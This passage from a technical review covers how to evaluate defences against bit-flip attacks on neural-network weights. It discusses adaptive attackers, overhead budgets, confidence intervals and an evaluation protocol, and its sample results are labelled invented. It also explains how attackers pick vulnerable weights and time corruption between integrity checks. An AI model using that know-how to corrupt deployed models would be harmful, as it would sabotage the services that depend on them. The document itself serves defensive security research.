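An attacker can also adapt by choosing a kind of attack the defence wasn't designed for. In Duan and colleagues' tests, ProFlip succeeded least often against *Aegis*, but on several benchmarks *Aegis* did worse against APA than defences that simply restrict weights to a few values. The test may not have been fair, because their copy of *Aegis* lost 17.2 points of accuracy on one network where its designers reported a loss of 1.26.

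### Requirements for a sound adaptive test

Research on adversarial inputs has shown how easily adaptive tests go wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences whose designers had all tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, similarly bypassed 12 defences against harmful or hijacked outputs from language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

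The attack should target the whole defence, which for *NeuroPots* means looking for the flips that leave the most damage after repair. The published expert attackers instead look for flips that do the most damage before repair, subject to a rule about which weights to avoid. Each uses only one such rule, so nobody has shown what an attacker could do by combining gradients, activity and repeated searches.

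An attack needs tuning for each defence, as Carlini's attacks on trapdoors showed. Evaluators should therefore report which settings they tried and how much computing time they spent. If they compare two defences, they should make a similar effort to break each one.

Two simple checks can reveal a weak attack. An adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the basic attack, because the attacker can always fall back on the basic one. A larger budget of bit flips shouldn't reduce the damage, because the attacker can leave the extra flips unused. *ObfusBFA* fails both checks. As the attacker flipped bits over a wider area, the accuracy of the protected ResNet-20 rose from 76.11% to 82.14%.

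Evaluators should report the worst case as well as the average, since an attacker can try several methods on a copy of the model and use the best one. Suppose one attack defeats a defence on models 1 and 2 out of ten, and another defeats it on models 3 and 4. Each has a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 40% of the models. Calculating this requires results for each model, which most papers don't publish. Their tables do at least contain results that are worse than the main claims:

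| Defence | Main claim | Worst result for an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroPots* | Detects every basic and expert attack | 36% of attacked ResNet-34 models not repaired |
| *BITSHIELD* | 97.51% of attempts fail | 24.8% of weight attacks succeed on one GoogLeNet |
| *ObfusBFA* | 100% mitigation | ResNet-32 loses 9.33 points of accuracy |
| PARDEF | Cuts attack success by about 40% to 70% | 69.7% of correctly classified images spoiled on one ResNet-32 |

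These figures measure different things and don't rank the defences. The *NeuroPots* row also leaves out the oracle, who would escape detection entirely.

Researchers should list every secret that the defence relies on and repeat the test with each one revealed. If learning a secret key raises the attacker's success rate from 10% to 15%, a leak matters little. If it raises the rate to 90%, the defence depends almost entirely on that key, and the operator needs to know how to protect it and how quickly to replace it.

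## What a defence may spend

An operator with unlimited time could compare every weight with a trusted copy before every inference. This would catch any flipped weight without decoys or statistical limits. A detection rate of 100% is therefore impressive only if the defence adds little overhead, and a defence that detects 95% of attacks may be the better choice if it adds a tenth of the overhead.

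### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds added to each inference, and the percentage increase | *NeuroPots* adds 0.11 ms to a ResNet-20 inference of 1.13 ms |
| Storage | Checksums, backups and any list of protected weights | The backup of ResNet-34's decoy weights takes 99 KB |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy with and without the defence, before any attack | One-shot decoys cost MobileNet-V2 1.93 percentage points |
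| Trusted memory | How much data the attacker must be unable to change | *NeuroPots* needs a safe place for its checksums and golden copy |
| Preparation | Training time, data and expertise needed before deployment | *BITSHIELD* runs the training set through the network to set its limits |
| Special hardware | Circuits that ordinary machines lack | *BARE-AI* needs counters built into the chip |

Designers can often save one resource by using more of another. *NeuroPots* needs no special circuits for its checksums, for example, but the checks take up inference time.

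A defence that takes more work doesn't always give a better result. Retraining a network to create decoys takes more work than the one-shot method, yet in tests by Liu and colleagues it reduced accuracy slightly more, by an average of 1.2 percentage points compared with 1.0. Retraining lost less accuracy on the three ImageNet networks and more on the other three. The main reason to retrain is probably that it makes the decoys harder to find.

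### The budget for *NeuroPots*

Liu and colleagues set two limits in advance. The defence could add at most 10% to the time of one inference, and fewer than 1% of a network's units could be decoys. They made an exception for ResNet-20, where decoys are 2.8% of the units. All six networks stayed within the time limit:

| Network | Normal inference | Added time | Increase | Backup of decoy weights |
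|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 ms | 0.11 ms | 9.7% | 3.7 KB |
| VGG-16 | 4.89 ms | 0.07 ms | 1.4% | 120 KB |
| AlexNet | 48.22 ms | 0.87 ms | 1.8% | 570 KB |
| ResNet-34 | 13.45 ms | 0.69 ms | 5.1% | 99 KB |
| MobileNet-V2 | 31.98 ms | 0.34 ms | 1.1% | 3.8 KB |
| WideResNet-28 | 12.19 ms | 0.55 ms | 4.5% | 330 KB |

The percentages can misrepresent how much work the defence does. ResNet-20 has the largest increase mainly because the network is fast. The checks on AlexNet take eight times as long as those on ResNet-20 but add only 1.8%. Papers should report both the percentage and the added milliseconds, since the percentage shows how many more machines a busy service needs, while the milliseconds matter to a system with a fixed deadline.

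The number of decoys is also a poor guide to how long the checks take. VGG-16 has five times as many decoys as ResNet-20, yet its checks take less time. An operator should measure the overhead on the actual network and machine. These timings come from a workstation running PyTorch, and reading a golden copy from a protected area of a processor could take longer.

A simple rule turns the budget into a number of decoys per layer:

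N = max(2, ⌈p × M / L⌉).

Here p is the share of units that may become decoys, M is the number of units in the network, L is the number of layers that will contain decoys, and the brackets mean rounding up. ResNet-20 has about 700 units, counting each feature map as one, and decoys in ten layers. With a 1% budget, this gives 0.01 × 700 / 10 = 0.7, which rounds up to one decoy per layer, so the recommended minimum of two applies. Two decoys in each of ten layers make 20, or just under 3% of the network. The rule itself therefore makes the exception for ResNet-20 necessary, and any small network would need a similar exception.

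ResNet-34 also appears to exceed the 1% limit. A standard version has roughly 8,600 units, counted the same way, so the limit would allow nine decoys in each of ten layers. The published setting is 15 per layer, or about 1.7% of the units. The extra decoys hardly affect the measured time, but a researcher who applied the stated limit would build a weaker defence than the one in the paper.

Adding decoys steadily increases the overhead. On ResNet-20, going from two decoys per layer to five increased the extra storage from 1.3% to 3.4% of the network's size.

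### Compared with what?

To show that decoys save time, Liu and colleagues also timed the random check that had to cover half of ResNet-20's units to detect 90% of attacks. It added 1.82 ms, so an inference took 2.95 ms, 2.6 times as long as normal. With the decoy check, an inference took only 1.24 ms.

The random check covered half the units, about 18 times as many as the 2.8% check, and took about 17 times as long, so the time per unit is about the same. The 2.8% check saves time by covering fewer units, which is safe only while attackers keep hitting the decoys. If the time grows in proportion to the number of units, checking all of them would take about 3.6 ms and more than quadruple the inference time, but an attacker who knew where the decoys were would gain nothing from avoiding them.

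Random checking is also a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues also compared the decoy check with two published detection methods, including fingerprinting. On AlexNet, both took 78 to 87 ms, which is 90 to 100 times as long as the decoy check and considerably longer than inference itself. Yet Chen and colleagues list fingerprinting with an overhead of only 7.20% in their comparison of defences. Liu and colleagues had changed how fingerprinting selects weights, and the implementations probably differed in other ways. A slow implementation of a competing defence can make a new one look efficient, so evaluators should use the competitor's own code where possible and check whether it reproduces the published overhead.

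### Guarding only the most important weights

A defender with limited resources can protect the weights whose corruption would do the most harm. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* ranks weights mainly by size, favouring early layers, and tests the effect of protecting only the highest-ranked ones. The table shows how much of its accuracy each network lost on average when an attacker could make up to ten flips.

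| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights guarded | About 1% guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |

The losses are percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points. ResNet-18 normally labels about 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so a loss of 88.87% leaves an accuracy of about 8%, and a loss of 58.83% leaves about 29%. That is a large improvement from guarding only 100 of nearly 12 million weights, but the network would still mislabel more than two-thirds of the pictures.

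The paper's text overstates the results. It says that guarding 0.001% of the weights halves the damage to ResNet-18, but the reduction is about a third. It also says that guarding 1% nullifies the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still loses 44% of its accuracy. Guarding the first 30 weights of that network had almost no effect.

The curve also has a large gap, which for a ResNet-18 runs from 100 guarded weights to 100,000, so an operator can't tell whether 1,000 would be enough. Tests at 0.01% and 0.1% would show where extra protection stops being worth adding.

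The attacker used the standard progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues, with three runs for each number of flips from one to ten. The paper describes no adaptation to the protection. An attacker who knew which weights were protected would search only the other 99%, as in the tests of *DNN-Defender*, and the loss on ResNet-18 might be well above zero. These results therefore show only the overhead of protecting against a basic attacker.

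The *RADAR* experiments give another reason to be careful about applying the zero to other networks. There, 84% of the flips that the same search chose on an 8-bit ResNet-20 were in fairly small weights, whereas this method mostly guards large ones. The best list may depend on the network and on how it stores its numbers.

A second experiment tested 16 vulnerable networks with 100,000 random sign flips. Protecting a small share of the largest weights preserved much of the accuracy, while protecting a random 20% of sign bits barely helped. This is unsurprising, because random protection would still let through about 80,000 of the flips.

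The storage a defence needs depends on more than the share of weights it guards. One copy of 100,000 sign bits takes only 12.5 KB, but the program also has to know which weights they belong to. In ResNet-18, a plain list of positions, at 24 bits each, would take 300 KB, or about 2.6% of the network's size in 8-bit form. A designer could avoid storing the list by calculating the positions when needed, but this would take time.

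*Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024), a thesis that preceded the CoarseHammer attack, describes a defence that selects what to protect by type instead of ranking individual weights. It keeps three copies of the few numbers that an 8-bit network stores in a more precise format, and uses the value that at least two copies agree on. An attacker must therefore corrupt the same number in two places. This added an average of 0.3% to inference time and 3.7% to model size, with a worst case of 8.2% for size. The overhead is low, but the defence stops only one kind of attack, because the ordinary 8-bit weights remain unguarded and progressive bit search can still target them.

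### *BITSHIELD* and the size of the last layer

*BITSHIELD* adds an average of 2.47% to inference time across ten compiled networks. Chen and colleagues kept the overhead low by calculating gradients only for the last layer, which their early experiments suggested was enough. Calculating them for every layer would have taken about as long as a second inference.

The overhead therefore depends on the size of that layer, which grows with the number of classes. Nine of the ten networks have ten classes, and their average overhead is 1.83%. The tenth, a ResNet50 for ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and an overhead of 8.22%.

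Chen and colleagues point out that the percentage overhead for the ImageNet ResNet50 was only 3.57 times that for the ten-class ResNet50 networks, although the ImageNet network has 100 times as many classes. The time added by the check rose 5.6 times, from about 0.5 ms to 2.73 ms. The percentage rose less because the ImageNet network was also slower without the defence.

For an operator with a 1,000-class network, 8.22% is the better estimate of the check's overhead, although it rests on one example. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step, so the average for these classifiers is a poor guide to the same check's overhead in a language model.

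### Costs that overhead tables leave out

If the detector isn't working, the decoys make ResNet-20 easier to ruin, because DeepHammer then needs only five flips instead of 16. An attacker could disable the detector, or an operator could switch it off to save time and leave the decoys in place.

This difference can matter a great deal on real memory. Under the earlier assumptions for the average Samsung module, an attacker who searches 256 MB has about a 58% chance of being able to flip a specific bit. If every bit is in a separate page, the chance of finding a place for all 16 is about 1 in 6,000, compared with about 1 in 15 for five. A real attacker could often replace an unavailable bit with another, so the true gap is probably smaller. An evaluation should still include a test with the detector off, to show how much the operator stands to lose.

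Modifying the weights has a drawback even if average accuracy barely changes. Chen and colleagues note that a modified network may give different answers from the original on some inputs, which could create new security problems. Two networks can both be 90% accurate and make different mistakes. A hospital that had approved the original might have to test the new version again, which could easily cost more than the extra computing time.

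### Checking less often

An operator can make any check cheaper by running it less often. If the check takes c milliseconds, an inference takes t, and the operator runs the check once every n inferences, then

increase in time = c / (n × t).

If a defence runs a check every n answers, the network may give up to n wrong answers before the next check, or about n/2 on average if the attack comes at a random moment. Doubling the interval halves the checking overhead but allows twice as many wrong answers.

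The table applies this to ResNet-20, using the measured time of 0.11 ms for the decoy check and the estimated time of 3.6 ms for checking every unit.

| Inferences per check | Increase, decoys only | Increase, every unit | Most wrong answers before the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 320% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 32% | 10 |
| 33 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 33 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1,000 |

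With the same 9.7% overhead, the operator can check the decoys at every inference or the whole network at every 33rd. At full speed, 33 inferences take about 40 ms, far less than the 66 seconds DeepHammer needs to ruin a network. If a few dozen wrong answers are tolerable, the full check seems better because it also catches an attacker who avoids the decoys. The decoy check is more attractive when every answer matters, as in a moving car.

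A full check also causes an uneven delay. One inference in 33 would take more than four times as long as the rest, which might break a deadline. The operator can avoid this by checking a different thirty-third of the network at each inference. The total cost stays the same, and a single flip waits about 17 inferences on average before the check reaches it. If an attack leaves k flips in different parts of the network, the average wait until the check reaches any one of them is only about

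n / (k + 1),

or between five and six inferences for five flips.

The operator should also vary the timing of the checks, since an attacker who knows the schedule can corrupt the weights just after one check and always have the full interval before the next.

### Why checksums can be expensive for language models

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decoding). Liu and Chen timed both stages on an NVIDIA H200 GPU handling eight requests together, each with a 2,048-token prompt. They compared *RADAR*'s checksums with their own defence, which rotates the values entering each layer. The percentages below are increases in time.

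| Model | Normal prefill | Normal decoding step | Checksums, prefill | Checksums, decoding | Rotation, prefill | Rotation, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 33 ms | 4.3 ms | 2.2% | −1.4% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 202 ms | 13.9 ms | 3.4% | 31.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 912 ms | 35.7 ms | 4.4% | 123.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,525 ms | 55.4 ms | 4.9% | 130.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

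The checksums can't really have made OPT-125M faster. Each figure is an average of only five timed runs, so differences of a percentage point or two may be noise.

For the two largest models, checksums add less than 5% to prefill time but more than double the time of a decoding step. The checksum has to read all the weights again, and reading weights is a much larger part of the work in a decoding step than in prefill. This is because the GPU uses each weight it reads for 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 tokens during prefill, but for only eight in a decoding step.

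The check takes about the same time in both stages. On Mistral-Nemo, it adds 75 ms to prefill (4.9% of 1,525 ms) and 72 ms to decoding (130.8% of 55.4 ms). The checksums would seem to add almost no delay if a paper reported only prefill, and would seem impractical if it reported only decoding.

These figures describe one software implementation, not the minimum overhead of checksums. Liu and Chen warn that the figures aren't reproductions of the original *RADAR* results, which came from a simulated Arm processor running image classifiers. The H200's memory can supply about 4.8 TB a second, so reading Mistral-Nemo's 10.2 GiB of weights should take little more than 2 ms. The check took 70 ms, so it evidently had a lot of room for improvement. Combining it with the read that the model already needs, as *RADAR*'s designers intended, might remove much of the extra work.

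The normal decoding step also takes far longer than this memory limit requires. If better software cut the step from 55 ms to 10 ms but left the check unchanged, the overhead would rise from about 130% to more than 700%. An overhead percentage measured against a slow baseline can therefore understate the relative slowdown on a well-optimised service.

Liu and Chen also timed *Forget and Rewire*, the defence by Nazari and colleagues that changes a transformer's connections. It increased prefill time by 149% to 759% and decoding time by 51% to 221%. Its original tests used much smaller models, and its designers had noted that it lacked optimised software. As with fingerprinting, it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from the method itself rather than this implementation.

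An operator can check the weights once per reply instead of at every token. For a 500-token reply from Mistral-Nemo, decoding takes about 28 seconds, and one check at the end adds about 73 ms, or less than 0.3%. As with *LM-Fix*, the operator would hold each reply until the check has passed.

Holding back the reply would also make users wait nearly half a minute, whereas most chat services show each word as the model writes it. A service that keeps showing words immediately could check every 50 steps, which would add about 2.6% overhead. But an attack could then affect up to 50 tokens in each of the eight replies before the next check.

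The rotation has to run at every decoding step, because the stored weights give correct answers only when the program rotates the incoming values. On Mistral-Nemo it adds about 2.3 ms per step, the same average time as running a full checksum every 32 steps. The rotation limits the damage from the first corrupted token onwards but raises no alarm, while the checksum reveals the attack after as many as 32 tokens in each reply. An operator could also use both, which would add about 8% to decoding time if running them together takes no longer than the sum of the two.

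## How many trials, models and attacks a fair comparison needs

Two defences with the same budget can get different scores by chance, and a perfect score may be partly due to a small test. For example, the perfect detection rates that Liu and colleagues report for *NeuroPots* each come from 50 attacks.

### What a perfect score supports

If a defence misses a share q of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it detects all n of them is

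(1 − q)^n.

A defence that misses 5.8% of attacks still has a 5% chance of detecting all 50 attacks in a test. A perfect score on 50 attacks therefore can't rule out a miss rate of about 6% at 95% one-sided confidence. For all but the smallest tests, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of attacks tested.

| Attacks, all detected | Highest miss rate still plausible |
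|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Some tests are as small as the one in the first row. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* tested its selective protection against only three attacks for each number of flips.

Pooling Liu and colleagues' results gives 2,100 detections in 2,100 attacks, which would lower the limit on the miss rate to 0.14%. But that limit applies only to the average over this mix of seven attacks and six networks. Any one of the 42 combinations could have a miss rate of several percent, and an oracle attacker, whom the tests didn't include, would escape detection every time.

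Small tests can also miss rare, severe failures. Liu and Chen flipped random bits in the language model OPT-125M with 500 different random seeds, and the model's perplexity passed 100 in 26 trials, or 5.2%. At that rate, a ten-trial test would show no such failures 59% of the time, and a 50-trial test would show none 7% of the time. Their defended models had no failures in 1,000 trials each, which is much better evidence than no failures in ten or 50.

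Testing a defence on many random faults adds little evidence about how well it handles flips chosen by an attacker. To test *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random faults into each language model, enough to measure the detection rate for random flips to within about a tenth of a percentage point. They tried published attacks on only one model, as a case study, and *LM-Fix* detected and repaired all of them.

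### Which differences are real

For a rate below 100%, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One good method is the Wilson interval. If p is the measured rate and n the number of attacks, the 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

After the basic DeepHammer attack on VGG-16, 46 of 50 models were repaired (92%, with an interval of 81% to 97%). The worst result in the *NeuroPots* tables is 32 repairs out of 50 (64%, with an interval of 50% to 76%), on ResNet-34 against the attacker who avoids sensitive weights.

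These two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is almost certainly real. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. The last column below gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal, calculated with Fisher's exact test or a close approximation.

| Comparison of repair rates | Models repaired | Chance if there were no difference |
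|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, basic DeepHammer, against ResNet-34, avoiding sensitive weights | 46/50 and 32/50 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-34, basic DeepHammer against avoiding sensitive weights | 43/50 and 32/50 | 2% |
| Basic DeepHammer, VGG-16 against MobileNet-V2 | 46/50 and 39/50 | 9% |
| All networks, progressive bit search against DeepHammer | 271/300 and 256/300 | 8% |
| All networks, DeepHammer against avoiding sensitive weights | 256/300 and 229/300 | 0.7% |
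| All networks, DeepHammer against avoiding active units | 256/300 and 224/300 | 0.2% |
| All networks, DeepHammer against avoiding often-hit units | 256/300 and 242/300 | 16% |
| All networks, DeepHammer against attacking only active units | 256/300 and 247/300 | 38% |

Avoiding sensitive weights or active units seems to make repair less likely. The other two expert attackers may be no more effective than the basic one. DeepHammer's scattered flips had a lower repair rate than those of ordinary progressive bit search on all six networks, but it is still uncertain whether they are harder to repair.

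The 2% in the second row also warrants caution because it is the largest drop among 24 combinations of network and expert attacker. If none of the expert attackers had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 38% chance of at least one result this unusual.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many attacks they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 33 attacks per defence if the true rates are 64% and 92%, about 200 if they are 80% and 90%, and about 435 if they are 90% and 95%. Fifty attacks per defence are enough to show that one defence is far better than another, but not to rank two good ones.

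### Fifty attacks on one model are not fifty models

All these calculations treat the attacks as independent. In *NeuroPots*, the 50 attack chains apparently target a single trained copy of each network, with one set of decoys. The intervals therefore apply only to other attacks on that copy and those decoys. A second copy, or the same copy with different decoys, could be easier or harder to protect.

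Hector and colleagues measured how much trained copies of a network can differ. They trained each network five times, changing only the random starting weights, and attacked each copy five times. The table gives the average number of flips needed to push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 25% and 11%.

| Copy | ResNet-20, to 25% | ResNet-20, to 11% | VGG-11, to 25% | VGG-11, to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
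| 1 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 27.4 | 13.2 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 113.2 |

Of the five copies of ResNet-20, the fifth needed 7.0 flips to reach random guessing and the fourth needed 27.4, almost four times as many. If a researcher attacked the fifth copy without a defence, then retrained the network with a useless defence and happened to get one like the fourth, the defence would seem to quadruple the number of flips needed. The researcher couldn't detect this problem by comparing accuracy, because all five copies were about 88% accurate and the most fragile was marginally the most accurate.

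A graded goal, such as 25% accuracy, reduces the variation between copies of VGG-11 but barely reduces it for ResNet-20, where the ratio between the hardest and easiest copies is still 3.4.

Extra attacks on the same copy can't make up for having too few copies. If n attacks are spread evenly with m on each copy, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same copy, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

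independent attacks. The ResNet-20 results for random guessing suggest a ρ of about 0.4, although five copies give only a rough estimate. The 25 attacks are then worth about ten independent ones, and 50 attacks on one copy would be worth between two and three. The correlation may be quite different for repair rates, which nobody seems to have measured across many copies.

The 95% interval for the average number of flips is about 10 to 28 when calculated from the five copies. Treating all 25 attacks as independent would give 15 to 23, which is much too narrow.

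Defences that need no retraining avoid part of this problem, because researchers can attack the same trained network with and without the defence. If a defence needs retraining, the undefended network should get the same extra training. Hector and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, changed the number of flips needed to ruin a fully connected network by about 45.

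### The VGG-11 that needed 56 flips, or 16

Even results for one trained model can differ. Hector and colleagues point out that a 2020 paper by He, Rakin and others contains two experiments on the same VGG-11. The attacker needed an average of 56.6 flips (standard deviation 35.2) to reduce the model to random guessing in one experiment, and 16.4 (standard deviation 1.14) in the other. When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, their average was closer to 56.

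The team behind the 2020 paper later released a VGG-11 that needed only ten flips, so that others could reproduce an easy attack. Its weights turned out to be very unusual. In each layer, all but one were close to zero, and the remaining one had a magnitude of about 3.

A single large weight makes bit flips in every other weight in its layer more dangerous, because the largest weight sets the scale factor. If the largest weight is 3, the scale factor is 3/127, or about 0.024, and flipping the top bit of any weight in the layer changes that weight by about 3. If the largest weight were 0.3, the same flip would change it by only about 0.3.

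The odd weights explain why the released model is so fragile. They may also explain the average of 16.4, but Hector and colleagues don't establish that. None of their own five VGG-11 models had such weights. A defence that only removed the one large weight from each layer could look excellent on the released model and do almost nothing for an ordinary one. Researchers should therefore check a model's weight distribution before using it as a benchmark.

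### What averages hide

The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of model. Hector and colleagues added one convolutional layer in front of a fully connected network and ran progressive bit search, which made almost all its flips in the last layer. When they allowed flips only in the first layer, the attacker needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. On the network without the extra layer, the same restriction made the attack much less effective. An evaluator who ran only one version of the attack would have overestimated the robustness of one of the two networks.

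Averaging over several attacks can then conceal the one that works. In the *BITSHIELD* experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same 187 successful attacks give very different rates:

| What the rate covers | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers on code and one on weights, ten networks | 187 of 7,500 | 2.49% | 2.2–2.9% |
| Attacks on weights, ten networks | 187 of 2,500 | 7.48% | 6.5–8.6% |
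| Attacks on weights, GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10 | 62 of 250 | 24.8% | 20–31% |

The first interval is the narrowest only because it covers the most attempts. The pooled rate depends on how many attackers of each kind the researchers included. If they had added a third code attacker with 2,500 failed attempts, it would have fallen to 1.87% without any change to the defence.

Luck can't explain GoogLeNet's 24.8%, although the worst of ten networks will look bad partly through bad luck. If every network had a true rate of 7.48%, the worst would typically show about 10%. All 250 attempts targeted one trained GoogLeNet, so a separately trained GoogLeNet might do better or worse.

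Chen and colleagues also report that, with 99% confidence, *BITSHIELD* stops at least 91.5% of attacks. They don't explain how they calculated this lower bound. Treating the 7,500 attempts as independent would give a bound of about 97%, so they may have allowed for some of the dependence between attempts.

Averaging flip counts is also a problem because some attacks never reach their goal. An attack that stops at a limit of 500 flips has no final count, and leaving it out makes the defence look weaker than it is. Abumandour and colleagues sensibly report both the share of runs that reached random guessing and the median number of flips in those runs.

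### A protocol with an example

The protocol below applies to any defence against weight-fault attacks. The example is an invented defence for an 8-bit ResNet-20. It stores checksums and a golden copy of a secret set of sensitive filters, which hold 5% of the weights.

1. **Fix the attacker's goal and fault budget.** In the example, the attack succeeds if accuracy is still at least 3 percentage points below the original after the defence has acted. The attacker can make ten flips, at most one per memory page, in anything stored in ordinary memory, including the defence's own data. Some tests leave that data out. The main fault model in *SANAI*, for instance, puts errors only in the protected layers and keeps the weights that carry the repair information clean.
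2. **Fix the defence budget.** The example may add 5% to inference time and 6% to storage, use 16 KB of trusted memory and cost half a percentage point of clean accuracy. It may not retrain the network.
3. **Train several copies.** The researchers train ten copies with different random seeds and make a new secret selection of filters for each. Even if a defence worked perfectly on all ten, as many as 26% of future copies could still be exceptions.
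4. **Include an undefended network and a simple baseline.** The baseline here guards randomly chosen filters of the same total size. If the new defence can't beat it, choosing sensitive filters was pointless.
5. **Run basic and adaptive attackers.** The basic attacker uses progressive bit search. The adaptive one knows that the guarded filters are sensitive ones, and tunes how many sensitive filters to avoid. Each makes 20 attacks on every copy, using different example inputs.
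6. **Report every rate with its denominator and interval.** With ten copies, the simplest interval is the average of their ten rates plus or minus 2.26 × s/√10, where s is the standard deviation between copies. False alarms need a denominator too, such as none in 100,000 clean inferences.
7. **Give the worst case.** This means the result for the strongest attacker, and for the copy on which the defence did worst.

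The invented results might look like this. Each row covers 200 attacks.

| Defence and attacker | Attacks detected | Models repaired | Repaired on the worst copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic | 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Random filters, basic | 80 (40%, interval 33–47%) | 8 (4%, interval 1–7%) | 0 of 20 |
| Random filters, adaptive | 76 (38%, interval 31–45%) | 7 (3.5%, interval 1–6%) | 0 of 20 |
| Sensitive filters, basic | 198 (99%, interval 97–100%) | 172 (86%, interval 80–92%) | 14 of 20 |
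| Sensitive filters, adaptive | 150 (75%, interval 66–84%) | 104 (52%, interval 41–63%) | 5 of 20 |

The new defence is clearly better than the random baseline against both attackers. A paper on it should report as its main result that it repaired 52% of models after adaptive attacks, and only a quarter on the worst copy. Leading with "99% detection" would be accurate but misleading, and so would averaging the two attackers to get a repair rate of 69%.

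The whole test takes 1,000 attacks, which is manageable for a small image classifier. Most researchers can't afford to train ten copies of a language model with billions of weights, but they can test several public models and fine-tuned versions of each, and limit their claims to models of that kind.

### Shared code

No common benchmark covers this whole protocol. The closest attempt is ichigyu's *NetFlip*, a software framework for comparing random faults, deliberate attacks and hardening methods in one experiment format. It records each flipped bit and the settings of each run, which would make it much easier to check a surprising result such as the 16.4 flips. So far it covers only one network, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and has no published release.

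Two tools from 2026 inject faults into language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) presents LLMFI, whose code is public. A configuration file sets the type of fault, where in the model it occurs and when during inference. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) presents LLMEI, which flips either a fixed number of bits or a fixed share of them. It treats the stored numbers as integers, which makes the flipping step more than 1,000 times faster and so makes running thousands of trials more practical. Both tools are mainly for studying accidental errors, so an evaluator would still have to supply the attacker's search.

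Some research groups have released code for their own experiments. Hector and colleagues published their code, training settings and detailed results, and Liu and Chen published the code for their rotation defence. *Artifact for “BitShield”* includes the defence's code and scripts for repeating the tests, but the nearly 50 GB of trained weights, compiled programs and results were available only on request.

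Adaptive attacks are the hardest part of an evaluation to share, because each must be designed for a particular defence. Researchers could at least publish the defended models, the attack chains and the result of every attack. Others could then calculate intervals and worst cases, and try stronger attacks on the same models.
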